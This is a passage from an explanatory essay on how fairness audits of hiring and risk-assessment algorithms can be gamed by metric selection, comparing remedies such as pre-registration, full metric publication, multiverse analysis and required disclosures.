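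Discrepancies between registered and published outcomes tend to favour the result researchers want, though a discrepancy alone doesn't prove bias. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2009 study in which 46 of 147 trials had different primary outcomes in the registry and the article. Of the 23 discrepancies whose direction could be judged, 19 favoured a significant result, as did 54 of 82 in a later sample. An auditor who wants to find no unfairness would instead have an incentive to favour non-significant results.

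A vague plan allows the same selection without a visible discrepancy. Prieto and colleagues cite a reanalysis of one trial in which eight definitions of a bleeding outcome gave odds ratios from 0.23 to 0.94 and p-values from below 0.001 to 0.89. If an audit plan commits only to comparing "selection rates", the auditor can decide later whether selection means passing the software's cutoff, getting an interview or getting the job.

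### One metric, every metric or a multiverse

Even a strict plan may not settle how many metrics the auditor should publish. Meding and Hagendorff lean towards reporting only metrics that the auditor can justify. Different metrics reflect different views of fairness, so publishing all of them can produce contradictory conclusions. This rule gives readers a clear answer and prevents an auditor from switching metrics later, provided that the auditor chose the metrics before the analysis.

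But readers can't tell from a justification why someone chose a metric. The first hypothetical company could sincerely argue that hiring software should treat qualified people equally, register equal opportunity as its only metric, and never publish its 12-point gap in selection rates.

A second rule is to publish every metric and explain why the auditor set some aside. Meding and Hagendorff also see merit in this, because it can expose hidden moral assumptions. The company would have to publish the 12-point gap and explain why it considers equal opportunity more important, and readers could then disagree with the explanation.

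The third possibility is a multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible combination of analysis choices. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the complete results alongside the system, and suggest that people with a stake in an algorithm could request such an analysis. They warn developers not to use the analysis to search for the evaluation with the best score.

Full reporting need not take a prohibitive amount of computing power. Evaluating one finished model in several ways takes little. Training thousands of alternative models takes much more, but Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their combinations of design decisions was enough to identify the most important decisions, though the ranking of minor ones was much less reliable.

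The result of a multiverse analysis still depends on which combinations its creator includes. The typical model in the experiment received 28 unfairness scores, with a median of about 0.37. Half of those scores came from comparing white people with everyone else, and without them the median would be about 0.65. A vendor could therefore make a model look fairer by adding lenient comparisons, and a critic could make it look less fair by removing them. For this reason, the auditor should register the list of combinations as well as the metric. The method also requires a primary fairness metric, so it doesn't settle which definition of fairness to use.

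### Whether full publication just lets readers pick

Critics of full publication can argue that it lets readers do the cherry-picking instead of the auditor. A vendor's press office would quote the smallest gap in the table, and an opposing lawyer would quote the largest. Meding and Hagendorff warn that when several metrics compete, "fairness issues become relative", and someone could use that to dismiss every complaint about an algorithm.

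If the full table is public, other people can check which results a reader has selected. When ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS, it included the figures that supported Northpointe's defence, so readers could see what each side was leaving out. If an auditor withholds the other metrics, nobody can make that comparison. Full publication makes it more likely that someone will find a gap by chance, but the auditor can use confidence bounds that hold for the whole table.

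This answers the concern about secrecy but doesn't help an official who has to approve or reject the software. The best compromise is probably the one used in clinical trials. The auditor names one primary metric in advance to determine the verdict, then publishes the others as secondary results with reasons for giving them less weight. Someone can still quote a secondary result misleadingly, but can't pass it off as the planned verdict without contradicting a public document.

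### What an audit should disclose

Developers often audit several methods for reducing bias and recommend one. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Yash Vardhan Tomar proposes nine disclosures for such audits. They fall into three groups:

- **What the auditor compared:** every method considered, the rule for choosing among them, and any methods that make identical predictions.
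- **How to interpret the comparison:** how much results change when the auditor reruns the audit with complete data, how many people have missing demographic information, and whether some groups are more likely to have it missing.
- **Who bears the cost:** gaps for combinations of race and sex, accuracy for the worst-served group, and how often the identity of that group changes between runs.

Tomar tested the need for these disclosures on US census data by hiding some people's race and sex from the methods. This changed the recommended method in 37.3% of cases. Rerunning the audit with complete data and a different random seed changed the recommendation 53.8% of the time. The reruns also used different samples of people, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. Even so, a reader who saw only the 37.3% would probably blame missing data for changes that also happen without it.

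Another example is a method that sets different decision thresholds for different groups. When it reduced a gap by race or sex, it made results worse for some combination of the two in 94.2% of cases, compared with 55.0% for ordinary reruns. Most of these cases came from versions that had lost too much accuracy for an auditor to recommend. Among the acceptable versions, the rate was 61.7%, with an interval that included 55.0%. A critic could quote only the 94.2% and a vendor only the 61.7%, so readers need both figures and the 55.0% baseline.

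New York's hiring law already requires some of this information, including results for combinations of race and sex and the number of people whose group is unknown. Tomar knows of no existing standard that requires the auditor to identify equivalent methods, report how much results vary between complete-data runs, or track which group is worst off. The proposal has not yet been tested with regulators or other intended readers, and the experiments used simulated missing data. The proposal also doesn't require a plan in advance, so an auditor could choose a metric because of the result it gives and then make all nine disclosures.

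Black and colleagues recommend measures that cover earlier stages. Companies would record every analysis they ran before choosing a model and dataset for the audit, report exploratory analyses separately, and register their fairness tests in advance. Vendors whose customers work in very different settings would provide a simple tool for testing the software on each customer's own data. The tool would help an employer in Tennessee whose vendor had tested only in California.

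### Private trial runs and control of the data

Researchers who register a clinical trial properly do so before any patient has received the treatment, so they can't know the result. But a company may already have years of applicant records. It can privately calculate a dozen metrics, register the one on which its software does best, and then follow the plan exactly. Black and colleagues acknowledge that pre-registration has important limitations outside experiments.

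Requiring new data solves only part of the problem. Testing the software on new applicants would probably expose a metric that looked good in the old records by luck, but a company could still choose a metric on which its software really does well. It could also register several plans and publish the result of only one. To prevent this, the registry would have to make every plan public and show which ones have no published result.

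Black and colleagues suggest that regulators could test models on a hypothetical population that the company hasn't seen, so that the company couldn't choose the test data or tune its model to those people. Developers can sometimes learn to do well on a hidden test set after repeated attempts, so the regulator would need to update it regularly. The regulator would also need to make the population realistic, because a model can treat groups differently in different places.

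For tests on real applicants, the auditor needs direct access to the company's records, because a registered plan doesn't show whether the company removed unfavourable cases before handing over the data. A log of analyses has the same weakness if the company writes it, but a computer system the auditor controls could record each analysis automatically.

### Who should choose the metric

An independent auditor has less reason than the vendor to prefer a lenient metric, but usually depends on the vendor or employer for payment. Some of the New York auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed described pressure from clients after bad results. A regulator could avoid that pressure by assigning auditors or setting the metric itself. But a metric that works for one use of an algorithm may miss the main harm in another. For example, New York's scoring rate can miss it when employers interview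 only the highest-scoring applicants.

Meding and Hagendorff raise the possibility of giving priority to the people an algorithm affects. This would involve those who have to live with its mistakes, but they may disagree. A qualified applicant might prefer equal opportunity, while someone who lacks qualifications because of past discrimination might prefer equal selection rates. The auditor would still have to decide whom to consult and how to settle disagreements, and should publish both decisions with the plan.

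Opposing parties could also write the plan together. Each side would name the metric it considers most important and the result that would change its mind, and a neutral analyst would calculate both metrics. If Bryan's and Gerber's groups had agreed in advance which elections would fairly test the voter wording, they might have needed fewer experiments. ProPublica and Northpointe would probably still have disagreed about fairness, but joint checks of the data might have caught the mistake in the reoffending rates before publication.

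A company that controls the records and can commission its own audit has little reason to accept such an arrangement, so a court or regulator might have to require it.
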